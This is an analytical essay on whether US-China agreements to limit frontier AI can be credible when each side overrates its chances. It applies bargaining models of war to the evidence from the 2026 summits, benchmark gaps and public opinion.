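# Can AI nonproliferation agreements be credible when rival states each believe they lead?

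## What would an AI nonproliferation agreement limit, and what would make it credible?

An AI nonproliferation agreement is a commitment by states not to build, or not to let others obtain, artificial intelligence above an agreed level of capability or computing power. The United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems, have no such agreement. Any proposal for one faces the problem that a state that expects to win a contest has little reason to call it off, and both sides may expect to win. Political scientists who study war speak of mutual optimism when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100 percent. To judge whether an agreement could survive mutual optimism, one first has to know what it would limit and what would make it credible.

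### Two meanings of nonproliferation

In nuclear policy, nonproliferation usually means keeping a weapon away from third parties. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the recognised nuclear powers promise not to help them do so. For AI, the third parties would be terrorist groups, criminals and perhaps smaller states, and the fear is that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen or break into a power grid. Washington and Beijing could cooperate on this without settling which of them is ahead, because neither would give up much advantage over the other. A Chinese government summary of the September 2026 summit, quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), says the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI".

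Nonproliferation can also mean restraint by the leading rivals themselves. In the nuclear case, a series of American and Soviet agreements beginning in 1972 capped the two countries' own missiles. Each side in such an agreement gives up something that directly affects the balance between them, so beliefs about who leads matter a great deal. This kind of agreement is harder, and most of what follows is about it.

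The two kinds overlap in practice. Suppose both governments forbade their companies to publish powerful models for anyone to download. The aim might be to keep those models from terrorists, but the ban would do more harm to whichever country relied more on publishing models to win users abroad.

The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China through export controls, which don't require China's consent or trust in its promises. These controls still affect bargaining because they change what each side expects to happen without a deal.

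### What a limit could apply to

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to produce a model. It is an attractive target for a limit because it is a single number and because very large training runs need large data centres that draw a lot of power. But algorithms improve, so developers can get the same capability from fewer operations, and a fixed cap becomes looser every year. A cap on training also does not cover the computing power a developer uses afterwards, when it runs many copies of a model or lets one copy work on a problem for a long time.

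A second possibility is to limit chips, since inspectors can count them and few companies can make the best ones. The American licensing rules for the H200, a chip from the US company Nvidia, give some idea of how this could work. As The Next Web reported after the Beijing summit of May 2026, the rules capped sales to China at half of Nvidia's sales in the United States, required an American-based laboratory to verify each shipment, and made buyers certify that they would not put the chips to military use. Counting chips by country would not be enough for an agreement, however, because the state that holds the chips need not be the one that uses them. The US Commerce Department faced the same problem, and in November it extended its restrictions to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions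 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Limits on capability target the danger most directly. For example, the parties might agree that neither will build a system able to carry out AI research without human help. But a developer often learns what a model can do only after building it. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try, and a developer could withhold its best model from testing.

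Finally, an agreement could cover the release of model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies once the weights are published. A rule on weights would therefore have to address theft as well as deliberate release. It would mainly keep AI from third parties, and two rivals could fully comply while continuing to race in private.

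### The bargaining model

The bargaining model of war is the usual tool for analyzing when rivals can reach a deal. Thomas Schelling was an early advocate of treating conflicts as bargaining, and James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, brought the model to prominence with a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fearon asked why rivals ever fight, since war destroys lives and property and both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the spoils it would produce.

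Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins it with probability *p*, and fighting reduces A's payoff by *c* and B's by *d*. A can then expect *p* − *c* from fighting, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *d*. These are their outside options, what each gets without an agreement. A will accept any share of at least *p* − *c*, and B will accept any deal that leaves A with at most *p* + *d*. The deals between those two points make up the bargaining range, and both states prefer them to fighting.

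With *p* at 0.6, *c* at 0.1 and *d* at 0.15, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.75. If A grows stronger and *p* rises to 0.7, the range runs from 0.6 to 0.85. Its width stays the same because it is the sum of the two costs. A lead in AI, even a large one, therefore does not by itself rule out agreement, but it does entitle the leader to better terms. Problems arise when the two sides use different values of *p*.

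When the model is applied to AI, "fighting" means continuing the race, and *p* is A's chance of gaining the decisive advantage. The model's costs of fighting include money, accidents caused by haste, the chance that developers lose control of a system, and the chance that the losing side attacks before it has lost. The parties divide things like permitted computing power, access to chips and a share in the economic gains, rather than territory.

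Fearon's model of war fits the AI race imperfectly in at least two ways. First, war starts only when somebody decides to end the peace, whereas the AI race is already under way and continues by default unless the rivals agree to limit it. Second, Fearon assumed that conflict leaves the two sides together worse off, which is a safe assumption about war. But an AI race also yields products, medicines and economic growth, and a government may count these as benefits that a limit would take away. Its net loss from racing then shrinks and may become a gain. If *p* is 0.6, *c* is −0.1 and *d* is 0.05, A wants at least 0.7 and B will concede at most 0.65, so no deal is possible even though both sides agree about who is ahead. Some of the disagreement over AI treaties is likewise about how bad the race is, and better information about who leads it would not help.

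Critics have also objected that the model treats each state as a single person. David Lake, another political scientist, argued in 2010 that it explained the Iraq War poorly, partly for this reason. The objection has some force here because private companies build most of the systems an agreement would limit. A government that signs has to bind firms whose interests differ from its own.

Even where a bargaining range exists, rivals may fail to reach a deal or to keep one. The literature gives two standard reasons.

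Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or intentions and the other does not. A government may know that it has an unreleased model its rival is unaware of, or that its program is weaker than it looks. Each side has a reason to lie about such things. A weak state gets better terms by appearing strong, and a strong state may hide the source of its strength so that its rival cannot copy or sabotage it. Each therefore discounts what the other says, and may demand more than the other will give.

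A commitment problem arises when a mutually beneficial deal fails because a party would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when neither side has secrets, because both can foresee the temptation and no court can enforce the deal. Robert Powell, who developed Fearon's argument in a 2006 article, traced the most important cases to large and rapid shifts in power. A state that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength. If AI capability can jump within months, an AI agreement clearly faces this problem.

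Fearon listed one more possible reason, that the thing in dispute cannot be divided. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins," which Lonergan quotes, suggests such a view of AI. Powell answered that rivals can still bargain over an indivisible prize, because the winner can compensate the side that gives it up in some other form. Whether the winner will keep doing so is a commitment problem.

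### Three tests of credibility

An agreement is credible, in the sense used from here on, if it passes three tests.

1. Signing: each side prefers the agreement to its outside option, which is to go on racing.
2. Compliance: once the agreement is in force, each side prefers keeping it to cheating.
3. Detection: each side can notice the other's cheating, and answer it, in time.

An agreement passes the signing test if a bargaining range exists when each side uses its own estimate of *p*, even if that estimate is wrong. Mutual optimism can make an agreement fail this test.

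The compliance test applies later, once a state has agreed to hold back. The worry then is breakout, a secret or sudden advance by that state. In an invented example, keeping the agreement is worth 0.6 to state A, a successful breakout is worth 0.9, and a breakout that state B catches in time is worth 0.4. If B catches cheating with probability *q*, cheating is worth 0.9 − 0.5*q* to A on average, so A does better to comply only if *q* is above 0.6. If the value of a successful breakout falls to 0.7, a detection rate of just over one in three is enough. How good inspection has to be therefore depends on how much a secret lead is worth, and nobody knows that number for AI.

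In the detection test, "in time" means while the other side can still answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. An inspection that finds a hidden data centre after that point fails the test. Verification methods also affect the signing test, because a state may choose to race rather than accept inspections that expose its secrets.

People who argue about AI treaties often confuse these tests. "China would never sign" and "China would cheat" describe different problems, which need different remedies. The same is true of claims Chinese analysts might make about the United States.

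### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They have also agreed, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions, but none of these commitments limits what either government may build.

The subject was marginal at the year's first summit, in Beijing in May. The trade and investment boards it produced left out AI and advanced semiconductors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. The Next Web reported that officials were considering a regular dialogue on AI risk but had no schedule or signed text.

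They got further when Xi visited Washington in September, though not because either leader wanted limits. The day before the main talks ended, Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported Trump as saying that he wanted to leave superintelligence (his administration's preferred word for AI) "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. The summit then produced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel,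 or what each side would have to tell the other.

Lonergan seems right that the September package has no provisions for verification or enforcement, would not restrain innovation on either side, and is not arms control. Lonergan classes it with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. In the bargaining model, such measures may ease the problem of private information, but they do nothing to solve the commitment problem.

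Describing American aims on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would show each side something of how the other tests its models, but not necessarily how strong the other's best models are.

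Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip restrictions. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured minimum safeguards but had not discussed what those would be. The next day Bessent announced a more specific understanding, that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. Its scope is uncertain because Bessent's own account, as carried by AsiaOne, refers at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major operations. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Udinmwen's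 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that more than a week later neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi set a precedent by affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rival states can easily sign such pledges because they require so little. A state can build the most powerful system it can and still leave the order to attack to a general. But violations would be hard to detect, because an outsider has no obvious way to tell whether a human officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

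The two presidents are due to meet once more this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne listed tariff cuts and the trade truce as the unfinished business for that meeting.

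## Do the United States and China each believe they lead?

The American government often says that the United States leads the world in AI. Similar claims by Chinese officials about China are much harder to find, and Chinese companies, scholars and even state media admit that the country's best models are behind. The premise that both rivals think they lead therefore needs checking.

A government's belief that its country leads in AI can mean that the country has the better AI today, that it will win in the end, or that it is ahead on whichever measure will turn out to matter. Mutual optimism concerns the chance of winning, so it doesn't require both sides to think they are ahead today. Suppose Washington puts its chance of winning at 70 percent and Beijing puts its at 45 percent. Both regard the United States as the favourite, but the estimates add up to 115 percent, so at least one of them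 is too high.

Governments sign agreements, so the beliefs of experts and voters matter only as far as they influence governments.

### What American officials say

President Trump has repeatedly claimed a large lead in 2026. Hass, Chan and Edelman's *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a Brookings Institution podcast, opens with a clip of him saying, "We are leading China by a lot." In August he told business leaders at the White House, "I never want to underestimate China, but right now we're way ahead," according to IANS's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). On 13 September a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down, as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had urged the day before. Trump argued against slowing down, saying that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to ABC News'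 *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Bessent, who describes himself as one of the point people on AI policy, sounds less sure that the United States leads. In another clip from the Brookings podcast, he calls China second and "trailing substantially". But on 23 June he told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk of AI was China getting ahead, which he ranked above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was saying that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

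The boasts about the present are compatible with the warnings about the future. Bessent seems to think that the United States is ahead but could still lose, and would suffer terribly if it did. Both kinds of statement also support the same policy of building quickly and regulating lightly, so neither is very reliable evidence of what officials believe. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, argued on the podcast that in the United States the race is largely a justification that politicians supply after the fact.

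Bessent also said in New York that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead." If other American officials reason this way, a Chinese offer to talk will strengthen their belief that the United States is ahead and make them less inclined to bargain away its lead.

But Bessent doesn't appear to think the United States leads in everything. In September he told Congress that the country needed more open-source models to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*).

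### What Chinese officials, companies and scholars say

Seth reported that in May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, described China and the United States as "two leading AI powers". Guo presented the countries as equals without saying which was ahead. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) quotes Xi urging China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. If anything, this suggests that Xi doesn't think China leads yet.

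Chinese state media often report that the gap is closing. In October, the article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (Sun, 2026) in the state-owned China Daily put the difference in performance between the two countries' top models at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". Sun is boasting about how quickly China is catching up, but in doing so concedes that the American models are still better.

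Other Chinese commentators are blunter. Guancha's *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* (2026), a Shanghai news site's interview about China's difficulties in competing with the United States on AI, acknowledges that Chinese models still trail the most advanced American ones. The interviewee, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, said China was weak in core technology, in turning AI into products and industries, and in the reach of its AI abroad. She also thought further American restrictions could backfire, because Chinese developers would stop chasing America's closed models and compete through open ones instead.

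Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese AI company MiniMax, gave his company's new model, M4, a score of 50 out of 100 at an event in Shanghai on 6 December. Chi and Xu (2026) reported his remarks in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* for the Global Times, another state-owned paper. Yan said that limited computing power had been the main constraint. He promised a stronger version soon and said that his engineers had made the model 55 times more efficient in two months.

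Yan's remark is good evidence that at least one prominent Chinese developer doesn't think he leads today. He may still expect to win, since a founder who blames a shortage of chips presumably expects to do better when he has more of them. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) relays from the Global Times the view of Chinese experts that American proposals to slow down are a way to contain China. These experts may likewise believe that China is behind but catching up.

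### How large the gap is

There is no agreed measure of how far one country's AI is ahead of another's. Published figures differ a good deal, mostly because they measure different things.

The smallest figure comes from Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. It put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 2.7 percent as of March 2026, according to Wu's *10张图，看懂中美AI较量*, a Chinese blog post comparing the two countries' AI industries. Wu adds that the two countries' models had swapped the lead several times over the previous year. If so, the gap on that measure must have passed through zero, and China Daily's 3 percent can't be the lowest on record unless the newspaper used a different measure.

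A percentage gap of this kind is easy to misread. The 2025 AI Index took the comparison from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. If the 2026 figure has the same basis and the top ratings are near 1,500, then 2.7 percent is about 40 points, which means that users would prefer the leading model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6 percent without changing anything about the models.

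The gap looks much larger on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs models through a fixed set of tests. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (Qi, 2026), an essay by a Chinese AI entrepreneur on why American models have pulled ahead again, lists the scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has 65, the best models from OpenAI and Google have 62, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47 and ranks twelfth. The same Kimi model ranked fourth on the previous version of the index, before Artificial Analysis added real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning problems and more private tests in late October.

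Chinese readers might suspect the tester of changing the standard unfairly, but Qi defends the change, arguing that a model's value now depends on whether it can finish complex work on its own. An earlier Chinese assessment, Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), reviewed user feedback and adoption data in June and found Chinese models close to Western ones on short tasks. They did worse on jobs that take hours, such as changing many files in a program or using several tools in sequence, where they tended to lose track of information. The author expected Chinese developers to need another one to two years to catch up on such complex coding. The weakness on long jobs would explain why the gap is small when people vote on single answers and large when models are tested on long tasks.

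Experts often prefer to state the gap in months, usually meaning how long ago the leader's best model performed as well as the follower's best model does now. According to Wu, people in the industry put China about two years behind when ChatGPT came out in 2022, and after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some analysts cut their estimate to about four months. Western experts generally said around six months in September, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026). In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months.

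All these estimates put the United States ahead, but they cover only models that companies have released. Experts disagree about the size of the lead. Edelman said on the podcast that it could be three, six or 18 months, depending on whom you ask.

### What the public thinks

Ordinary Americans mostly don't share their government's confidence. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June, using a panel that represents the adult population. Asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, 36 percent said China and only 12 percent said the United States, while 18 percent thought the two were about equal and 33 percent were unsure. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to put the United States first, by 17 percent to 9, but in both parties more people chose China than the United States.

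People in other countries also rate China highly. Public First, a London consultancy, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of them, including Canada, Britain and France, a clear majority thought China was ahead in AI capability and innovation, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. China is not among the countries the article names, so the survey shows how others see China rather than what Chinese people believe about themselves.

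These majorities disagree with every measurement above. The Next Web suggests that people have absorbed headlines about cheap and capable Chinese models. Or people may hear "AI" and think of robots and phone apps, where China may well be strong. Whatever the cause, this pessimism among Americans could complicate a deal. A president who agreed to freeze both programs to preserve an American lead would have to defend the bargain to voters, only one in eight of whom thinks the lead exists.

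### Different measures and different leaders

So far "ahead" has mostly meant having the most capable models. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that the contest over models is only one of several. The others are over computing infrastructure, over whose technology and standards the rest of the world adopts, and over the use of AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one doesn't automatically carry over to the others, and Kahl thought it plausible that each country would end up leading in some.

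Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, made a similar case to a US House committee in April. Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, estimated that China's best models were several months or more behind those of the United States. He said the United States would have the decisive advantage if the contest depended only on computing power and the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental work a person can. But Chan thinks Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical things.

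The table gives some of the measures on which one country or the other can claim to lead.

| Measure | Ahead | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable released models | United States | 65 against 47 on the Artificial Analysis index | Qi |
| Computing power | United States | US firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, Chinese firms about 10 percent | Kahl |
| Data-centre capacity | United States | 52 gigawatts against 28 at the end of 2025 | Wu |
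| Use of open models | China | About 41 percent of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | Huxiu |
| Humanoid robots | China | One company, Unitree, made over 5,000 in 2025 | Chan |
| Electricity for expansion | China | More spare capacity in the grid and more new supply on the way | Hass and colleagues |

One could add everyday consumer apps to these, since *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) reports that experts at a Hong Kong conference in June put China ahead. An American official who cites the first three rows and a Chinese official who cites the last three can both be right on every fact. They disagree about which rows will decide the contest, or about what the two countries are competing to achieve.

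The second kind of disagreement creates a problem for the bargaining model, which assumes one prize that only one side can win. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025), an academic from a leading Chinese university describes hundreds of Chinese companies competing to build things with immediate uses, and says that the idea of AGI does not drive Communist Party policy. If Washington defines winning as reaching AGI first, and Beijing defines it as making China's economy more productive, both could win. Their estimates of their own chances of winning could therefore add up to far more than 100 percent without either side making a mistake.

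The two countries' aims may not be so different. Kulacki relies on one unnamed expert at a conference in Tokyo, and most other accounts of what Beijing wants come from American analysts. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers, also talk about reaching AGI. He also says that Chinese laboratories pursue efficiency largely because they can't get enough chips. A country that can't win on computing power has an obvious motive to play down its importance, and might change its mind if chips became plentiful. Not everyone in China accepts that the country is strong in applications, which Cai listed among its weak points.

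How much a lead in models matters depends on whether it compounds. Edelman argued that power lies in spreading AI through the economy, and that a model with perfect test scores is of little use if it stays in a laboratory. On this view, a six-month lag hardly matters. Qi worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. If that process is under way, the country with the best models improves them faster, and a six-month lag could grow until robots and cheap open models no longer make up for it. Chinese developers could once narrow the gap by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, but American companies are now trying to prevent this.

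### How far the premise holds

Taken literally, the premise that each government thinks its country has the better AI today is probably false. The US government does think so, and the measurements support it. There is little evidence that the Chinese government does, since even China's own newspapers and company founders say the country is catching up.

A weaker version is more plausible, in which each side rates its own chances higher than its rival rates them. American officials speak as if the United States is ahead and will stay ahead unless it makes mistakes. The best evidence of China's view may be what its government does. Chan compares its effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry to the Manhattan Project. Such an effort takes years to produce results, so Beijing seems to expect the contest to still be open by then. This isn't conclusive, because China would also want its own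 chips as protection against American export controls, even if it expected to remain second. Still, if China expects to catch up, the two sides' estimates of their own chances could easily add up to more than 100 percent.

Leaders' public statements may also differ from their beliefs. Trump has voters and investors to impress, a Chinese founder who complains of a chip shortage may be hoping to get more chips, and both governments have reasons to misstate their strength to each other. Xi's private estimate of China's chances could be much higher or lower than anything published in China Daily, and his and Trump's private estimates would determine whether the two could agree on a limit.

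## How can mutual optimism block a deal that would benefit both sides?

The idea that rivals fight because each overrates its own chances comes mainly from the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey. In *The Causes of War* (1973), Blainey compared diplomats to merchants. What each government demands for a concession, and what it will give for one, depends on what it thinks it could get by force. If the two sides' terms are too far apart, talks fail. Blainey believed that most wars begin this way, in a crisis where "both sides have conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". In 1870, for instance, France and Prussia each went to war fairly confident of beating the other.

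Blainey's main evidence is that peace tends to last longer after a decisive war, which settles who is stronger. Gaps of only five and eight years separated the indecisive wars of the mid-eighteenth century, whereas a long peace followed Napoleon's defeat. The pattern is suggestive but hard to test, partly because people tend to decide afterwards which wars were decisive. Blainey counts the First World War among the most decisive of the last three centuries. *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of the book's 2025 edition, calls Germany's defeat indecisive and points to the Second World War as the sequel. A thoroughly beaten country may also keep the peace because it has no army left, whatever it believes about its strength.

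Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect AI to make such disagreements more likely, because it is harder to count than planes or missiles. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it.

### Why the estimates don't converge

Blainey attributed much of the optimism to national moods and to leaders' refusal to face facts. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked how sensible leaders could make the same mistake when both sides could avoid the losses of a fight by finding out whose estimate is wrong.

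Leaders might disagree about their chances in a war because patriotic feeling biases them, because war is so complicated that analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions, or because they have different facts. Only the last explanation fits Fearon's strict definition of rationality, under which two people with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. But private information can't be the whole explanation, because the two sides could share it. Each side's incentive to mislead the other prevents them from doing so.

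The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows how mutual optimism can block a deal. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put his own country's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that it attacked at once. If "almost certain" means 90 percent, the two estimates add up to 140 percent. The Japanese knew more than the Russians about Japan's reformed army and, through better intelligence, about Russian weaknesses in the region. They were willing to compromise and had good reason to want the Russians to lower their estimate. But the Russians would not have believed Japanese boasts about the quality of their troops, and revealing the plan of attack might have ruined it.

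Fearon also proves, for a simple bargaining game, that announcements a state can make without risk or sacrifice do not change the risk of war. If a claim of strength won concessions, weak states would make it too, so the other side learns nothing from it. By this reasoning, Trump's public statements that the United States is far ahead should do little to change Beijing's estimate.

Fearon acknowledges a weakness in the argument. If secrets about military strength often caused wars, diplomatic records should show leaders reasoning that a stubborn rival must be stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear instance. He suggested that the difficulty of judging power might matter more than secrets. The same may be true of AI, given the disagreement over which measures matter.

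### How much optimism rules out a deal

In Fearon's example, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain of winning, each thinks fighting is worth $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80.

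To state this generally, let A put its own chance of winning at *pA* and B put its own at *pB*. Let *cA* and *cB* be what racing costs them, as shares of a prize worth 1. A wants at least *pA* − *cA* from an agreement, and B wants at least *pB* − *cB*. They can agree only if the two demands add up to no more than the prize, which means that

*pA* + *pB* − 1 ≤ *cA* + *cB*.

The left side is the excess optimism, the amount by which the two beliefs add up to more than 100 percent. The right side is the total cost of racing, which the two sides would save with a deal. Mutual optimism therefore rules out a deal only when the excess is larger than that cost.

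Suppose A believes it has a 0.70 chance of winning the race for a prize worth 1, B believes it has a 0.65 chance, and racing reduces each side's payoff by 0.10. A will then accept no less than 0.60 and B no less than 0.55. These demands add up to 1.15, so no division of the prize satisfies both. If A's true chance is 0.55, racing is worth 0.45 to A and 0.35 to B, and splitting the prize 55–45 would leave each of them better off by 0.10. But A rejects this split because it expects 0.60 from racing, and B rejects it because it expects 0.55.

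A deal may still be possible when the disagreement is smaller. If Washington put its chance of winning at 70 percent and Beijing put its own at 45, the two estimates would add up to 1.15, an excess of 0.15. A narrow bargaining range would remain if each side's costs were 0.10, but not if they were 0.05. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI, so the formula can't show whether Washington and Beijing are too optimistic to agree. Judging that would take some idea of how costly the two governments think the race is, as well as evidence of mutual optimism.

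Leaders can be wrong about costs as well as about their chances. Lehmann recalls Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who predicted in the 1890s that an industrial war would be long and fought from trenches. Most military experts expected a short war, and the policymakers of 1914 ignored Bloch. Underestimating the cost of a contest by 0.1 has the same effect on the deal condition as overestimating the chance of winning by 0.1.

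### Adding a shared catastrophe

A race to build very powerful AI may also end without a human winner. Rendall and colleagues regard loss of control over the technology as a new danger, which earlier arms races did not have. Let *r* be the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe worth zero to both sides, and assume for now that an agreement removes this risk entirely. A then expects (1 − *r*)*pA* − *cA* from racing, and B expects (1 − *r*)*pB* − *cB*. The condition for a deal becomes

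(1 − *r*)(*pA* + *pB*) − (*cA* + *cB*) ≤ 1.

With the example's beliefs and costs, this holds once *r* reaches about 11 percent. The table shows how the required risk rises with optimism when racing costs each side 0.10. All of its numbers are illustrative.

| A's and B's beliefs about their own chances | Sum of minimum demands if *r* is zero | Risk needed for a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.45 | 0.95 | None |
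| 0.70 and 0.65 | 1.15 | 11 percent |
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 1.40 | 25 percent |
| 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.80 | 40 percent |

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for a state that races, based on surveys of AI researchers. In the example, that risk would bring the two demands down to a total of about 0.95, which leaves a little room for a deal. But a deal depends on how large governments believe the risk is, and they may not believe the researchers.

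The 11 percent threshold depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe is. Valuing it at zero makes it no worse than losing the race, which seems wrong if the catastrophe is human extinction. If it is as bad as winning is good, a value of −1, a risk of about 4.5 percent is enough for both sides to sign. But a limit on AI would probably not remove all the danger. If the agreement left a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, again valued at zero, the risk from racing would have to be about 15 percent before both sides would sign.

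Treating *r* as shared may also be wrong, because a government that is sure of its lead may be equally sure that its own engineers can build the system safely. Suppose A thinks a catastrophe could happen only if B won. A would get nothing from B's victory even without a catastrophe, so the danger does not reduce the 0.60 that A expects from racing. If B reasons the same way about A, the two sides again demand 0.60 and 0.55, and no level of risk makes a deal possible. The danger can help produce a deal only if each side thinks that it might cause the catastrophe itself, or that a catastrophe would be much worse than defeat.

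The strength of this objection depends on how dangerous governments believe AI is. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that states willing to negotiate a limit would probably share the belief that AI is dangerous, and notes that leading figures in AI from both countries have signed a statement saying so. This assumption is reasonable for governments that are already negotiating, but it doesn't help explain why they would start. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful. They think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical.

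### How talks can fail even when a deal exists

The deal condition compares what two sides want but leaves out how they negotiate. Slantchev and Tarar (2011) add the negotiation in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, using a standard model from the study of crises. They were responding to Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, who had denied that mutual optimism could lead rational states to war.

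The model has two states, S and D. S is satisfied with the status quo, and D is dissatisfied because it could get more by fighting. S makes a single offer, and if D rejects it, they go to war. D may be strong, with a chance *ph* of winning, or weak, with a lower chance *pw*. D knows whether it is strong, but S knows only the probability *q* that it is.

The easiest way to solve the model is to start from D's decision. D accepts any share worth at least as much as fighting, which is *ph* − *cD* if it is strong and *pw* − *cD* if it is weak. S therefore has only two offers worth considering:

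- The generous offer, *ph* − *cD*, secures peace for certain. If D turns out to be weak, S has paid *ph* − *pw* more than it needed to.
- The low offer, *pw* − *cD*, gets S better terms if D is weak. If D is strong, it fights, and S loses the *cD* + *cS* that it would have saved by making the generous offer.

S does better with the generous offer when the expected loss from fighting, *q*(*cD* + *cS*), is greater than the expected overpayment, (1 − *q*)(*ph* − *pw*). This happens when *q* is above the threshold

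*k* = (*ph* − *pw*)/(*ph* − *pw* + *cD* + *cS*).

If *ph* = 0.7, *pw* = 0.4 and each side's costs are 0.1, the generous offer is 0.6, the low offer is 0.3, and *k* = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If S thinks there is an 80 percent chance that D is strong, it makes the generous offer and keeps 0.4. If S thinks the chance is 50 percent, it prefers the low offer, which leaves it with 0.7 if D is weak and 0.2 if D is strong, an average of 0.45.

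Slantchev and Tarar call S optimistic when *q* is no higher than *k*, and D optimistic when D is strong. The possible results are as follows.

| | D is weak | D is strong |
|---|---|---|
| S is pessimistic (*q* above 0.6) | D accepts 0.6 | D accepts 0.6 |
| S is optimistic (*q* at most 0.6) | D accepts 0.3 | D rejects 0.3 and fights |

Talks fail only when both sides are optimistic. Optimism on one side alone changes the terms of a deal but does not prevent one, because a pessimistic S offers enough to satisfy any opponent and a weak D accepts even the worst offer S would make.

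In an AI negotiation, S might be an American government content with its lead, and D might be a Chinese government that wants a larger share of the world's computing power. Washington would not know whether Chinese laboratories had stronger models than the ones they had released. If it thought this unlikely, it would offer little, and a China that did have such models would refuse and continue the race.

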